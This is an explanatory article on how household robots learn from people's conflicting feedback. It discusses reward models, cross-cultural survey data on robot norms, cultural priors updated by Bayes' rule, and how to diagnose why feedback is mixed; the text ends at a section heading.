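# How robots can learn individual and cultural preferences when people disagree

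## What a robot learns from people's feedback

A household robot does physical work in a home, such as cleaning floors, tidying toys or carrying plates. Engineers program some of its behaviour in advance, and it learns the rest from people, who show it what to do, correct it, or tell it which of its actions they liked. Those people often disagree, and what the robot should learn when they do is a question for robotics, machine learning, voting theory and moral philosophy.

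Suppose a robot helping to serve dinner notices that one dish contains peanuts, and a remark it heard earlier suggests that a guest may be allergic to them. The robot could interrupt the conversation to say so, mention it quietly to the host, or do nothing because the guest's health is the guest's own business and the suspicion may be wrong. A sensible person could defend any of these choices, and people surveyed about such cases choose differently.

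Four terms help to describe what the people at the table want. A preference is what one person would rather have happen, whether or not they think others should want it too. The host may prefer the quiet word just because she hates a fuss. A norm is a rule of conduct that most members of a community follow and expect one another to follow, like the rule against interrupting. A value is something people consider worth protecting or pursuing, such as safety, privacy or honesty. Values can justify preferences and norms, and they can conflict, as safety and privacy do here. Culture is the norms, values and habits that members of a community share and pass on. The community can be a nation, a religion, a region or a generation, and most people belong to several at once.

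A person's preferences can differ from the norms they expect a robot to follow. A guest may find the rule against interrupting tiresome and break it among friends, yet still expect a robot to obey it at someone else's table. If the robot asked what the guest likes, it would get a different answer than if it asked how it should behave. Values are even harder to infer from behavior. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) gives the example of a person turning off a light, who may want to save electricity or to help a baby outside the picture fall asleep. A robot needs the reason to determine when it should stop copying the action.

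### Five forms of feedback

A programmer would struggle to write all this down as rules, because people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can define it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives this difficulty as a reason for training language models on human judgements, and it is at least as great for behaviour at a dinner table. So the robot has to learn from what people do and say in response to it. Their feedback takes five main forms, and each carries different information.

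- In a demonstration, a person does the task or guides the robot's arms through it. The robot gets one complete way of acting that this person finds good enough, but no view of the alternatives and no sign of which details mattered. A host who walks round the table to murmur in a guest's ear has demonstrated discretion, and also a route round the table.
- A correction changes an action that is already under way. If the host raises a hand as the robot starts to speak, the robot learns that she would rather it stopped, and it learns exactly when. It may not learn what she wanted instead.
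- A good or bad label judges a single action against a bar that the robot cannot see. Two people may rank the three options at dinner in the same order and still label the quiet word differently, because one of them is stricter.
- A comparison asks which of two actions a person prefers. That gets rid of the hidden bar. But someone who dislikes both must still pick one, and a single pick does not show by how much it won.
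- A spoken instruction can include a condition and a reason: if it concerns somebody's health, tell me first, because they may not want the others to know. One sentence then covers many future dinners. The weak point is whatever the speaker left out, for instance whether the rule still holds when the guest has already lifted the fork.

A robot can follow some instructions only if it has a record of earlier behaviour. *居家机器人，何时进家门？* (苏, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report from a technology fair in Wuzhen, describes a robot dog built by China Mobile. Its owner can ask for things to be done as usual, and the robot passes the request to a large AI model, which sets the rice cooker and other appliances. The request gives almost no detail about the settings, so they have to come from the owner's habits.

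Of the five forms of feedback, only an instruction can easily make clear whether the robot is learning a preference or a norm. The host's raised hand might mean that she personally hates fuss, or that people don't do that sort of thing in company. The difference matters when the robot works for someone else, because a norm would probably apply in the neighbours' home too, while her own dislike of fuss is weak evidence of what they want.

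### From feedback to action

To use feedback in situations it has never met, a robot needs some way to generalise. One common way is a reward model, a learned function that gives each possible behaviour a score meant to predict human approval. Developers of language models usually train theirs on comparisons, and the standard formula for doing so is one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

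P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two behaviours, and P is the probability that a person comparing them will choose a. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If the quiet word to the host scores 2 and the interruption scores 1, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the formula gives 1/1.37, or about 0.73. The model therefore predicts that people will choose the quiet word about 73 times in 100. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result.

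Training uses the same formula in reverse, to find the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For each choice, the training program computes a penalty, log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))), and it adjusts the scores to minimize the total. With the scores above, a rater who picks the quiet word adds a penalty of 0.31, while one who picks the interruption adds 1.31. If 73 raters in 100 favour the quiet word, the total is lowest when its score is almost exactly 1 higher than the interruption's.

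The formula has a single r and no term for the person choosing. It assumes that all raters share the same underlying scores and choose differently only because human judgement is noisy. That is sometimes a fair description, as when a hundred people all lean mildly towards the quiet word and now and then pick the other option. But the same count could come from 73 people who always want the quiet word and 27 who always want the robot to speak up at once, perhaps because they have seen an allergic reaction. The fitted gap is 1 in both cases. Halpern and colleagues point out that when raters really do disagree, fitting the scores is aggregation as well as estimation. Aggregation means combining many people's judgements into one ranking, score or choice, and here the formula determines whose judgement prevails without anyone having decided it.

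Makers of home robots also have a practical reason to keep a single r. Liu Shaoshan, a roboticist who directs a centre for embodied AI in Shenzhen, says it is impossible to train a separate system for each household. He is quoted in the Wuzhen report, edited by 苏 for the website of the Chinese broadcaster CNR. If so, robots have to adapt to each home without a new round of training.

To turn scores into actions, a robot needs a policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. The simplest policy always takes the action with the highest score. Language-model developers commonly use a softer rule, which starts from the model's existing probabilities and shifts them towards high-scoring responses. In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues work through, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(βr), where r is the response's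 score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. In principle, the same rule works for a robot's actions. Suppose the quiet word and the interruption start out equally likely, and the quiet word again scores 1 higher. At β = 1 the robot chooses the quiet word 73% of the time, just as the raters did. At β = 5 it does so more than 99% of the time, so the minority's preference almost disappears from the robot's behaviour.

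### Values from the planner's training

The household's feedback is only one influence on what the robot does at dinner. Many household robots now use a vision-language model to choose the next action. Such a model takes in pictures and text and answers in text, and its developers trained it on enormous collections of both before it was used in a household robot. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robot capabilities for the research institute Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) list Physical Intelligence, Figure and Google DeepMind among the companies that have built robot models on top of vision-language models. They also expect general-purpose chat models to make more of the decisions, such as what needs doing or where an object belongs. In Figure's *Helix*, an earlier design, one part of the system works slowly on goals, and another turns its output into movements 200 times a second.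 The slow part would handle a question like whether to interrupt about the allergy.

A robot that uses a vision-language model also takes on whatever the model learned in training about how to behave. Han and colleagues tested ten vision-language models used in robotics on 8,707 computer-generated pictures of household scenes, each with a list of actions the robot could take next. In one, the hallway floor is wet and a woman is crouching against the wall in tears, so the robot can mop or comfort her. The researchers had each model pick the most appropriate action five times, reshuffling the list each time. They then scored the values behind the actions with the Bradley-Terry formula, counting each pick as a win for the value behind the chosen action over the values behind the others. Safety scored high, as did accommodation (fitting in with people's routines), while privacy scored low in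 model after model.

No household had asked for that ordering. At the dinner table, a planner with these defaults would probably lean towards warning somebody and give the guest's privacy less weight. This is a guess, because the experiment used still pictures and no robot moved. A model that picks an option from a list may also choose differently when it has to find the options itself.

Some robots have no such inheritance. 1X, which makes a humanoid for the home, derives actions from a model that learned to generate video. Figure changed its approach in September 2026. Its previous model had started from a vision-language model, but Helix 2.5 started from random settings and learned first from recordings of human behaviour, according to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese business report. Such a system still isn't neutral, because the recordings also contain people's habits and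 somebody chose which people to record.

### Home robots in late 2026, and why a body matters

The robots people own at home are mostly simple. The International Federation of Robotics' *Executive Summary WR 2025 Service Robots* (2025) puts 2024 sales of consumer robots at about 20.1 million, 97% of them for domestic tasks such as cleaning floors. The roughly 7,000 full-size humanoids sold in 2025 were for commercial and professional use, according to the federation's release in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). There is demand for humanoids at home. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) reports 10,000 bookings in five days for its NEO robot and promises the first deliveries in 2026. Their abilities are catching up more slowly. Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) reported in October that Figure's humanoids completed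 56% of their trials at tidying, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that were new to them.

A robot that serves food has to settle questions that a chatbot can leave open, because it may not get a second try. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's answer can ignore it or ask for another, and nobody else needs to see the first one. But if a robot serving dinner suspects that a guest has an allergy and announces it, everyone at the table hears, and no later correction can make the guest's health private again. If it keeps quiet and the suspicion is right, the guest may eat the dish before anyone can correct the robot.

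A robot also acts in a space that people share. A chatbot can give two users with opposite tastes different answers, but the host and her husband have one robot and one dinner. If they disagree about interruptions, whatever the robot does will affect them both. Han and colleagues also note that a household robot is physically present in people's private space, so its choices affect their safety, privacy and dignity at the same time.

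Some people around a home robot never agreed to any of this. Children, elderly relatives and pets can wander into its path at any moment, which 苏 lists among the hard problems for home robots. Visitors also come within range of its sensors. NEO has two cameras and a set of microphones that can detect which direction a voice comes from. In the allergy case, the guest has the most at stake but has given the robot no demonstrations, corrections or labels, so it has learned how to treat her entirely from other people.

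## How well culture predicts what a person expects of a robot

A robot that has had no feedback from a guest still has to decide how to treat her. If it knows which country she comes from, it could start from what people there usually want. Knowing her country helps more when average preferences differ widely between countries and people within each country want similar things.

The allergy dilemma comes from *Perceptions of Domestic Robots’ Normative Behavior Across Cultures* (Li, Milani and colleagues, 2019), a survey that measured both. The researchers described 15 household scenes to 301 people in the United States and 435 in China, with two or three possible robot actions for each scene. Participants rated each action separately from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so they could approve of all of them or none. The researchers asked what a robot should do, which is closer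 to asking about norms than about personal taste.

The published results cover six scenes, including the allergy. In another, a robot that has learned to keep right meets someone walking towards it on the same side of a hallway. In a third, the robot is asked to judge someone's outfit. In a fourth, a pipe bursts or a fire breaks out while the owner is in the bathroom. In a fifth, the robot has to order groceries without knowing how the owner likes to pay. The table gives the mean ratings that differed between the countries. The standard deviations in brackets measure how widely individual ratings spread around each mean.

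| Scene and action | United States | China | Chance that a person from the higher-rating country gives the higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy: take no action | 1.66 (0.98) | 4.21 (1.87) | 89% (China) |
| Allergy: interrupt and tell everyone | 4.49 (2.03) | 3.56 (1.75) | 64% (US) |
| Hallway: make way to accommodate the person | 5.61 (1.54) | 4.64 (1.52) | 67% (US) |
| Hallway: keep to the right | 2.65 (1.65) | 3.34 (1.62) | 62% (China) |
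| Outfit: judge honestly | 5.40 (1.60) | 4.69 (1.53) | 63% (US) |
| Outfit: be tactful | 3.94 (2.00) | 5.14 (1.57) | 68% (China) |
| Bathroom emergency: go straight in | 5.35 (1.86) | 4.56 (1.96) | 61% (US) |
| Bathroom emergency: knock first | 4.32 (2.00) | 4.79 (1.77) | 57% (China) |
| Groceries: ask the owner | 5.97 (1.14) | 5.35 (1.38) | 64% (US) |
| Groceries: look up past purchases | 3.72 (1.98) | 4.47 (1.79) | 61% (China) |

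Every difference in the table is statistically significant, but few would change what the robot does. Participants in both countries most favoured telling only the owner about the allergy, giving way in the hallway and asking how to pay. On average, they preferred different actions only for the outfit, where Americans leaned towards honesty and Chinese participants towards tact, and for the bathroom, where Americans wanted the robot to barge in and Chinese participants very slightly preferred that it knock.

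Details of the scene often mattered more than the country. When the outfit belonged to a friend, Chinese participants rated honesty at 4.20 and tact at 5.63. When it belonged to a stranger, honesty rose to 5.61, at least as high as the average American rating, and tact fell to 4.47. A robot programmed to assume that Chinese users want tact would therefore be wrong when the outfit was a stranger's. Americans' ratings hardly changed with the relationship. In both countries, people were more willing to have the robot barge into the bathroom for a fire than for a burst pipe, and less willing to let it hold its course in the hallway when it met someone elderly or disabled.

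### How much two countries overlap

The last column of the table follows from the means and standard deviations, on the assumption that ratings in each country follow a normal distribution. The chance that a random person from country A rates an action higher than a random person from country B is then

P(A higher) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where m is a mean, s is a standard deviation, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. For "take no action", the means are 2.55 apart and the square root comes to 2.11. Their ratio is 1.21, and Φ(1.21) is about 0.89. For making way in the hallway the ratio is only 0.97/2.16, or 0.45, which gives 0.67. Pure chance would give 0.50. The approximation is crude, especially for "take no action", because ratings are whole numbers and most Americans were near the bottom of the scale.

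If a robot met one American and one Chinese person and had to guess which of them cared more about its making way, it would be right about two times in three. Usually, though, it meets one person and has to estimate what that person wants, which is harder. Li and colleagues also report that nationality is associated with 39% of the variation in ratings for "take no action" and 8.8% for making way. Typical error is proportional to the square root of the remaining variation, so knowing a person's nationality would reduce the error in predicting their rating by about 22% for "take no action" and less than 5% for making way. For the other actions in the table, the reduction ranges from about 1% to 5%.

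Even the allergy result doesn't justify assuming that a Chinese host would want the robot to keep quiet. The mean of 4.21 and standard deviation of 1.87 imply, under a normal approximation, that about 44% of Chinese participants agreed that the robot should do nothing, 35% disagreed, and the rest were in the middle. The researchers suggest that the cultural gap arose partly because food allergies are less common in Asian countries and people there take them less seriously. If so, some of the gap reflects disagreement about danger rather than manners.

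Age or sex could account for part of any gap between the American and Chinese participants. Li and colleagues recruited both groups online, through Amazon Mechanical Turk and a similar Chinese platform. The Americans were on average 40.6 years old and the Chinese participants 30.9, and women made up 51% of one group and 64% of the other. The researchers also chose the six scenes because they were the most informative of the fifteen, so the other nine probably show smaller differences between the countries.

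Their broader claim that Americans gave higher ratings to options such as "always tell the truth" also needs care, because it doesn't hold in the sixth scene, where an investigator wants the robot's evidence about an accident. There, the average rating for always telling the truth was 4.71 across both countries. Americans averaged 3.99 when the owner was responsible and 4.70 when the owner was not, so the Chinese average must have been higher. Whether people want honesty, loyalty or tact from a robot depends on the situation, and nationality is a poor summary of those preferences.

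### Other comparisons between countries

An older survey found a wider gap on a more general question. In *Culturally Variable Preferences for Robot Design and Use* (2014), Lee and Šabanović asked 73 people in South Korea, 46 in Turkey and 99 in the United States how much they would want a robot's help in various places. For the home, Koreans averaged 4.01 on a five-point scale, Turks 3.76 and Americans 2.78. By the same calculation as before, a randomly chosen Korean would want a robot's help at home more than a randomly chosen American would about 78% of the time. Religion and exposure to robots in the media, two popular explanations, did not account for the national differences.

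Nationality mattered less, though, on questions about how a robot should behave. All three groups preferred a robot with partial autonomy. When Lee and Šabanović asked whether a robot should understand etiquette, social norms and hierarchy, nationality had no significant effect, but older participants wanted this more. A robot might therefore predict a user's answer to this question better from her age than from her nationality. The American and Korean samples were also geographically narrow, since 70 of the 99 Americans lived in Bloomington, Indiana, and all the Koreans lived in Seoul. Differences between these samples may not hold between the two countries as a whole.

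Japanese and American people differ in some of their moral judgements of robots but share a pattern. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) gave 786 Japanese students and 499 American online workers a story about a runaway train carrying four miners. An inspector, a man in one version and a robot in the other, could save the miners by opening a chute, but this would kill another worker. Participants first said whether opening the chute was morally permissible, then learned what the inspector had done and said how much blame the inspector deserved.

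The researchers expected the two countries to differ on permissibility because Edmond Awad and colleagues had found that people in Japan were somewhat more reluctant than Americans to sacrifice one person for several. The countries did differ clearly on the human inspector, with 39.7% of Japanese participants permitting the sacrifice, against 56.8% of Americans. For the robot, the figures were 50.6% and 54.8%, a difference that could easily be chance in samples of this size. Predicting the Japanese view of robots from the Japanese view of people would therefore have overestimated the disagreement between the two countries.

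In both countries, participants blamed a robot that let the four miners die more than they blamed a man who did the same (23.7 against 14.3 on the study's scale), with no sign that the difference depended on nationality. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that norms reflect a community's religion and customs, while blame draws on more general ways of judging causes and intentions. The dilemma is remote from housework, and the Japanese participants were on average 16 years younger, but the result is still a reason not to treat "what the Japanese think of robots" as one quantity.

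Many other comparisons are too small to be conclusive. Lim, Rooksby and Cross (2020), in *Social Robots on a Global Stage*, reviewed 50 studies from two decades and found that varied methods and low statistical power made it hard to generalise. One experiment, on how close a robot should stand, used 12 German and 12 Arab participants. With groups of 12, a study would detect a difference as large as the hallway gap between Americans and Chinese only about three times in ten. Another study in the review compared 36 Japanese participants with two Koreans and three Chinese. Such studies will miss real differences and tend to overstate the ones they report, because only a large measured gap can reach significance in a small sample.

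### What people do when they walk past each other

All of these studies recorded answers to questions, but behaviour is a better guide for a robot that has to get down a corridor. For *ACME* (Marpally, Wang and colleagues, 2026), eight teams in the United States, Germany, Spain, Singapore and Japan steered robots among pedestrians. All but the Spanish team filmed the pedestrians from above, for a total of 43.5 hours. For each pair of moving pedestrians who came within four metres of each other, the researchers found the moment when the two were closest and noted whether each had the other on the left or the right.

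Pedestrians in the United States and Germany, where drivers keep right, overwhelmingly passed each other on the right. In Singapore and Japan, where drivers keep left, they tended to pass on the left, but less consistently, especially in narrow corridors. In dense crowds, people followed one another in lanes. A robot in Bonn or Michigan could therefore start by passing on the right with some confidence, but in a crowded corridor in Tokyo it would do better to watch the people in front of it.

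Culture is well suited to predicting which side people pass on, because passing sides are a convention in which people need to choose the same side but it hardly matters which. People have no such need to agree on personal space. In open areas, the distance that people kept in front of them was similar across the sites, though slightly smaller in Germany and slightly larger in the United States. People kept less room at their sides in corridors than in open areas, and Marpally and colleagues caution against reading the remaining differences as cultural because the corridors varied in width. Germany and Singapore also had only one site each, both universities, so the data cannot separate the habits of the country from those of the campus.

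Circumstances can change what people need from a robot even when the people stay the same. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation in *PopNavShift*. They gave 600 invented personal profiles to the language model Gemini 3.7 Flash, asked it how each person would react to an approaching robot, and turned its answers into walking speeds, clearances and readiness to yield. They then tried three ways of steering a robot through crowds of these simulated people. In the most telling test, they took 202 profiles, changed one entry in each to give the person a deadline, and ran the same encounters again.

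The deadline reversed which of two ways of steering delayed pedestrians less in 22.4% of comparisons, but reversed which gave the robot a shorter travel time in only 8.6%. It reduced the average pedestrian delay caused by two of the robots and increased the delay caused by the third, which pulls aside early and waits. The simulated people were the same throughout, so the robot could not have used a fixed trait of theirs, such as culture, to determine which way of steering to choose.

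These crowds are synthetic. Tan and colleagues left demographic details out of the profiles and say that the populations do not represent any real culture. The size of the effect also depends on how pedestrian movement is modelled. In a smaller comparison across several populations, one model gave reversals in about 11% of cases and another in 35%. The simulation shows that being in a hurry can have this large an effect on which robot is best, but not how often it does among real pedestrians.

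### Culture as a starting guess

Weak evidence can still be useful if the robot gives it the right weight. A cultural prior is a starting guess about a person based on their community. The robot then revises this guess using the person's own feedback, with Bayes' rule determining how much to change it.

Suppose a robot is learning how far away one person wants it to stand. In her community the average preferred distance is 1.2 m, and individual preferences spread around this with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. The robot can't observe her preference directly. It sees signals, such as a step back or a wave to come closer, and each one gives her preferred distance with an error of about 0.4 m. After four signals that average 0.8 m, the best estimate is

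estimate = (m/τ² + n·x/σ²) / (1/τ² + n/σ²)

where m is the community's mean, τ the spread between persons, n the number of signals, x their average and σ the error in one signal. The weight on the community is 1/0.3², or about 11.1, and the weight on her own signals is 4/0.4², or 25. The estimate is (11.1 × 1.2 + 25 × 0.8)/36.1, about 0.92 m. It lies more than two thirds of the way from the community's average to her own signals, and the remaining uncertainty has fallen from 0.30 m to 0.17 m.

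In the formula, the community's average has as much weight as σ²/τ² signals from the person, here 0.16/0.09, or about 1.8. After one signal of 0.8 m, the estimate would be 1.06 m, because the community's average still has more weight than the person's feedback. The person's feedback has more weight from the second signal on, and after twenty signals averaging 0.8 m the estimate is 0.83 m.

The spread τ determines whether the prior works as a guess that feedback can correct or as a stereotype. If the designers assumed that members of the community differed by only 0.1 m, the community's average would count as much as 16 signals, and after the same four signals the robot would still stand at 1.12 m. If they set the spread to zero, the robot would treat each step back as an error in the signal, and no amount of feedback would move it. Even with a perfectly accurate mean, the robot adapts too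 little in both cases because the designers wrongly assumed that people in the community are all alike. The standard deviations in Li and colleagues' data are strong evidence against that assumption.

By the same reasoning, if R² is the share of variation associated with nationality, knowing someone's nationality is as informative as R² × σ²/τ² signals from the person herself. If the noise in the distance example is typical, nationality is as informative as about a sixth of one signal for making way in the hallway, where R² is 0.088, and about two thirds of one for "take no action" in the allergy scene. Nobody has measured the noise for those judgements, so the exact figures mean little, but a robot would probably learn more from a single honest correction than from knowing someone's nationality. Nationality is most useful when signals are very noisy, or when the robot has to act before it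 gets any.

### Robots that start from cultural knowledge

The most thorough attempt at such a system is CARESSES, a European and Japanese project that built care robots for older people. *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers wrote knowledge bases for English, Indian and Japanese culture and installed the software on Pepper, a talking humanoid robot about four feet tall. When the robot met a resident who identified as English, it waved and brought up subjects such as football, Hollywood films or the Second World War. It could follow up with a related video, song or memory game.

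In the second week, the robot began adapting to each resident's own preferences. If a resident said that he disliked football, it remembered this and tried other sports. It also applied what it learned to related subjects, so it might talk to an English resident who enjoyed sumo wrestling about other parts of Japanese culture. The comparison robot also adjusted to each resident's answers, but it used a smaller general knowledge base and did not apply what it learned to related subjects. It also had no information about residents' backgrounds, so it might greet an English resident with a bow and ask about Bollywood.

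This design has most of what a cultural prior needs. Residents named their own culture, so the robot did not have to guess it from a face or a surname, and their answers could overrule the prior. One weakness is that the robot only learns about subjects that somebody raises. If it starts with football, it soon finds out who hates football, but it may take a long time to find out who loves Bollywood. To correct for this, it would have to try an unlikely subject now and then.

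The trial randomly assigned residents of eight care homes in England and one in Japan to the culturally informed robot, the comparison robot or no robot. Those with a robot had up to 18 hours with it over two weeks. Thirty-three people finished the trial: 15 who identified as English, 15 as Indian and three as Japanese. On a standard scale of emotional wellbeing, residents with the culturally informed robot did better over time than residents without a robot (p = 0.019), and so did the combined group of residents with either robot (p = 0.031). Loneliness scores improved slightly, but not significantly, and physical health did not change significantly.

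Both significant results compare having a robot with not having one, so company, novelty or the music could explain them instead of culture. The informative test is between the two robots, but the published statistics imply that only 11 residents completed the trial with the comparison version, so that test could have detected only a very large difference. The health questionnaire has eight scales and the trial made four group comparisons, so one or two of the 32 tests would pass the usual significance threshold by chance. CARESSES showed that a robot can use cultural knowledge and then defer to the individual's preferences, but it is still unclear whether that knowledge made anybody happier.

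Other designs drop the second step. *S.E.A.G.R* (Hussain, Bhura and colleagues, 2026) presents a greeting robot for conferences that reads a visitor's badge, looks up their nationality and performs the gesture listed for it. The robot bows to visitors from Japan, greets those from India with a namaste, and invites Americans, Germans and Brazilians to shake hands. If it can't match the badge, it nods. A camera also estimates the visitor's mood from their face, but this affects only the gesture's size and speed and the robot's tone of voice.

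In the formula, this robot has a spread of zero, so any two visitors from Mumbai get the same greeting, whatever they do. Hussain and colleagues have not tested it with users. They acknowledge that a bow or a namaste from a machine could seem patronising, and that the system does not ask people how they want a robot to greet them. They suggest starting with a neutral greeting and adapting to the response, which would probably have been the better design.

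### The stereotyping objection

Ornelas, Smith and Mansouri (2023) argue in *Redefining culture in cultural robotics* that the field mostly treats culture as nationality, which ignores subcultures, hides finer differences within a culture and excludes refugees and stateless people. This exclusion is an ethical problem as well as a scientific one, because the people left out are often already marginalised, and Ornelas and colleagues warn that excluding them from research can ostracise them further.

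*Does cultural robotics need culture*, a paper that draws on the philosophy of science, argues that there is no single best definition of culture, because different definitions are useful for different parts of robotics. The evidence from surveys and corridor studies fits that view. Which side people pass on depends on where they are walking now. Their favourite topics of conversation may depend more on where they grew up, and whether they want a robot to have good manners depends on their age. A robot with a single field for "culture" would have to combine all of these influences.

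Migrants show the problem with assigning each person to one culture. Suppose a woman grew up in a community where people prefer a personal distance of 1.2 m and has lived for twenty years in one where they prefer 0.9 m. In the hallway, the robot should follow the local convention, since everybody else will. For her personal distance, it has no good reason to choose either community, so it can give both equal weight at first and adjust the weights as it observes her signals. If both communities have the same spread of 0.3 m, four signals averaging 0.8 m shift the weights to about 64% for the new community and 36% for the old one, and the combined estimate is 0.86 m. Using only the old community would have given 0.92 m, and using only the new one 0.83 m. These estimates are 9 cm apart, although their starting points were 30 cm apart, so the robot's initial assumption about her culture soon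 matters much less.

CARESSES sensibly had its robot follow the culture that participants said they belonged to, whatever country they were in. Its Indian participants, for example, lived in England. This approach still assumes that a person has one main culture. For a refugee whose community appears in no knowledge base, the robot should start from the average of everybody, assume that the person may differ from it a lot (a wide prior), and learn quickly from what the person does.

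A robot that assigns one culture to a whole household can misjudge people in a mixed one. Suppose a husband comes from the first community and his wife from the second. Their average preferred distance of 1.05 m suits neither of them, and a robot that assumes they share a preference will treat his steps back and her waves to come closer as noise. It needs a separate estimate for each person. The couple's children may resemble one parent, both or neither, so the robot should start with a wider prior for them than for either parent.

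Dissenters within a community are harder to learn about, because their signals can violate the updating formula's assumption that errors are random and cancel out. A young woman may want the robot to speak up about allergies but never contradict her parents-in-law at the table herself. If the robot learns only from what she does in company, her signals will all agree with the family's norm. Forty of them would mislead it more than four, because it would grow surer of the wrong answer. The robot could ask her in private. Developers could also group people by their feedback instead of by nationality, but that would not help her as long as she tailored her feedback to her relatives.

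Part of the objection remains even when the robot guesses correctly. Someone who uses the namaste gesture every day may still resent it from a robot that chose it because of her passport, and no choice of τ changes that. A designer can, however, consider how a wrong or unwelcome guess would feel to the person who receives it. If a robot stands 30 cm too far away, the person will hardly notice and can wave it closer. A ritual gesture or a remark about her supposed customs shows her what the robot has assumed about her, and she can't undo it. Cultural priors are therefore much better suited to choices like distance than to choices like these gestures and remarks.

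Predictions based on culture are also least safe when a robot would rely on them most. A guest at her first dinner in the house has given no signals, and an allergy may come up only once, so the robot may have no chance to correct its first guess. The robot can look for an action that people from different backgrounds accept instead of guessing which group she belongs to. Speaking quietly to the host is one such action in Li and colleagues' data. It ranked first on average among both American and Chinese participants, although their averages differed sharply on whether the robot should keep silent.

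## Why feedback to a robot is mixed

A robot that has worked in one home for months no longer depends on guesses about where people come from, but the feedback it gets will conflict. Suppose it clears each dinner plate as soon as somebody finishes eating. On some evenings the family thanks it, and on others somebody waves it away. Its next step should depend on why the feedback conflicts, and there are five common reasons.

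### Five sources of contradictory signals

The simplest reason for mixed feedback is error. The wife reaches for the salt, and the robot mistakes the movement for a wave and records an objection she never made. The robot can best handle such errors by averaging over several signals. If one signal in ten is wrong and the errors are independent, the majority of three signals is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the majority of five is wrong 0.9% of the time.

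Averaging fails when feedback is mixed because of hidden context, meaning facts that shaped a person's feedback but are missing from the data the robot learns from. Perhaps the wife waves the robot away on Fridays because her father comes to dinner and eats slowly. The robot records the wave but not the father's visit, so if it follows the majority of its signals, it will hurry him every week. It needs to ask what was different about Friday. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" more broadly, to include random noise and the identity of the person giving feedback. That suits the paper's mathematics, but a robot has to distinguish these causes to decide what to do about a conflict.

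Some apparent contradictions disappear once the robot describes the situation in more detail. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a nursing robot that learns to be quiet in a patient's room and later learns to answer when the patient asks a question. The two rules clash only if the robot treats every visit to the room as the same situation. Malle and colleagues also showed people pictures of eight settings, such as a library and a restaurant, and asked what one is supposed to do there. Of the 80 most common answers, ten for each setting, 70 came up in only one setting.

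People also change their minds. The husband liked prompt clearing in January, but by June he has decided it makes dinner feel rushed. In this case, the robot should track his feedback over time and give recent signals more weight. If a signal's weight halves every month, one from January counts for a thirty-second of one from June. But a robot that discounts old signals quickly has fewer left to average out errors.

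Two people can also disagree about facts. The husband may want the plates cleared at once because he believes dried sauce stains the glaze, while his wife thinks it washes off. Both want clean plates, so the robot should give them relevant facts, such as how last night's plates came out of the dishwasher.

Finally, they may disagree about values or tastes. She likes to linger and talk among the dishes, and he likes a clear table. Neither has made a mistake, so the robot should keep a separate record for each of them. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) describes a similar contrast for a robot that finds lost items. A dog owner might like it to follow a scent and bark when it succeeds, while someone used to smart devices might want a methodical search and a chime.

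### When a clash of values is a disagreement about danger

In the allergy case, two people who weigh safety and privacy identically can still give the robot opposite instructions. Suppose the host and her sister both think a serious allergic reaction would be 100 times as bad as telling the table about the guest's health. The host puts the chance of a reaction at 5%, so she expects silence to do five times as much harm as speaking (0.05 × 100). Her sister puts the chance at 0.5%, so she expects silence to do half as much harm as speaking. The host therefore wants the robot to speak up, and her sister wants it to keep quiet. If the robot recorded only their choices, it would wrongly infer that one cares about safety and the other about privacy.

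If the sister then learns that the guest carries an adrenaline injector, she may raise her estimate to 5% and agree with the host. Their brother might accept the same 5% and still want silence, because he thinks a reaction would be only ten times as bad as the exposure. He would change his mind only if he thought the chance was above 10%. His disagreement with the host is about values, so agreeing on the chance of a reaction doesn't resolve it.

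Li and colleagues suggest that beliefs about danger explain part of the gap between American and Chinese ratings. To test this, researchers would need to ask each person how dangerous they thought the dish was, or tell everyone to assume the same risk.

A robot has to be careful about informing people, though. It may have the facts wrong, and if it tells the sister about the injector, it reveals something about the guest's health. It would do better to explain in general terms how severe peanut reactions can be.

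### Three tests

The robot can repeat a question to the same person, change one fact in it, or ask for reasons. The five sources of mixed feedback usually produce different results in these checks.

| Source | Repeat the question | Change one fact | Ask for reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The odd answer seldom comes back | No consistent effect | The person disowns the signal |
| Hidden context | The answer is stable in the same circumstances | The answer changes with the circumstance that matters | The person names the circumstance |
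| Change of mind | The new answer is stable, and the old one does not return | Circumstances do not explain the change | The person says they used to think otherwise |
| Disagreement about facts | Each person repeats their own answer | People converge when they assume the same facts | They give different beliefs |
| Disagreement about values or tastes | Each person repeats their own answer | The gap remains when they assume the same facts | They give different priorities, or just say what they like |

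None of these tests is conclusive. Someone who remembers an earlier answer may repeat it to seem consistent, so the robot should wait until another evening to ask again. People can also be wrong about their own reasons. If the wife says she waves the robot away because of her father, the robot can check whether she still does it on a Friday when he is absent.

A robot can also ask for reasons to tell a taste from a norm. Malle and colleagues point out that many people put milk in their coffee without demanding that others do the same, but they do demand that others queue in a coffee shop. If the wife would object to anyone clearing plates while a guest is eating, the robot has probably learned a norm. Malle and colleagues propose that robots practise in text or virtual reality, where the robots can point out inconsistencies in their teachers' feedback and ask for clarification. The researchers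 had not yet tested the full method.

### How often people contradict themselves

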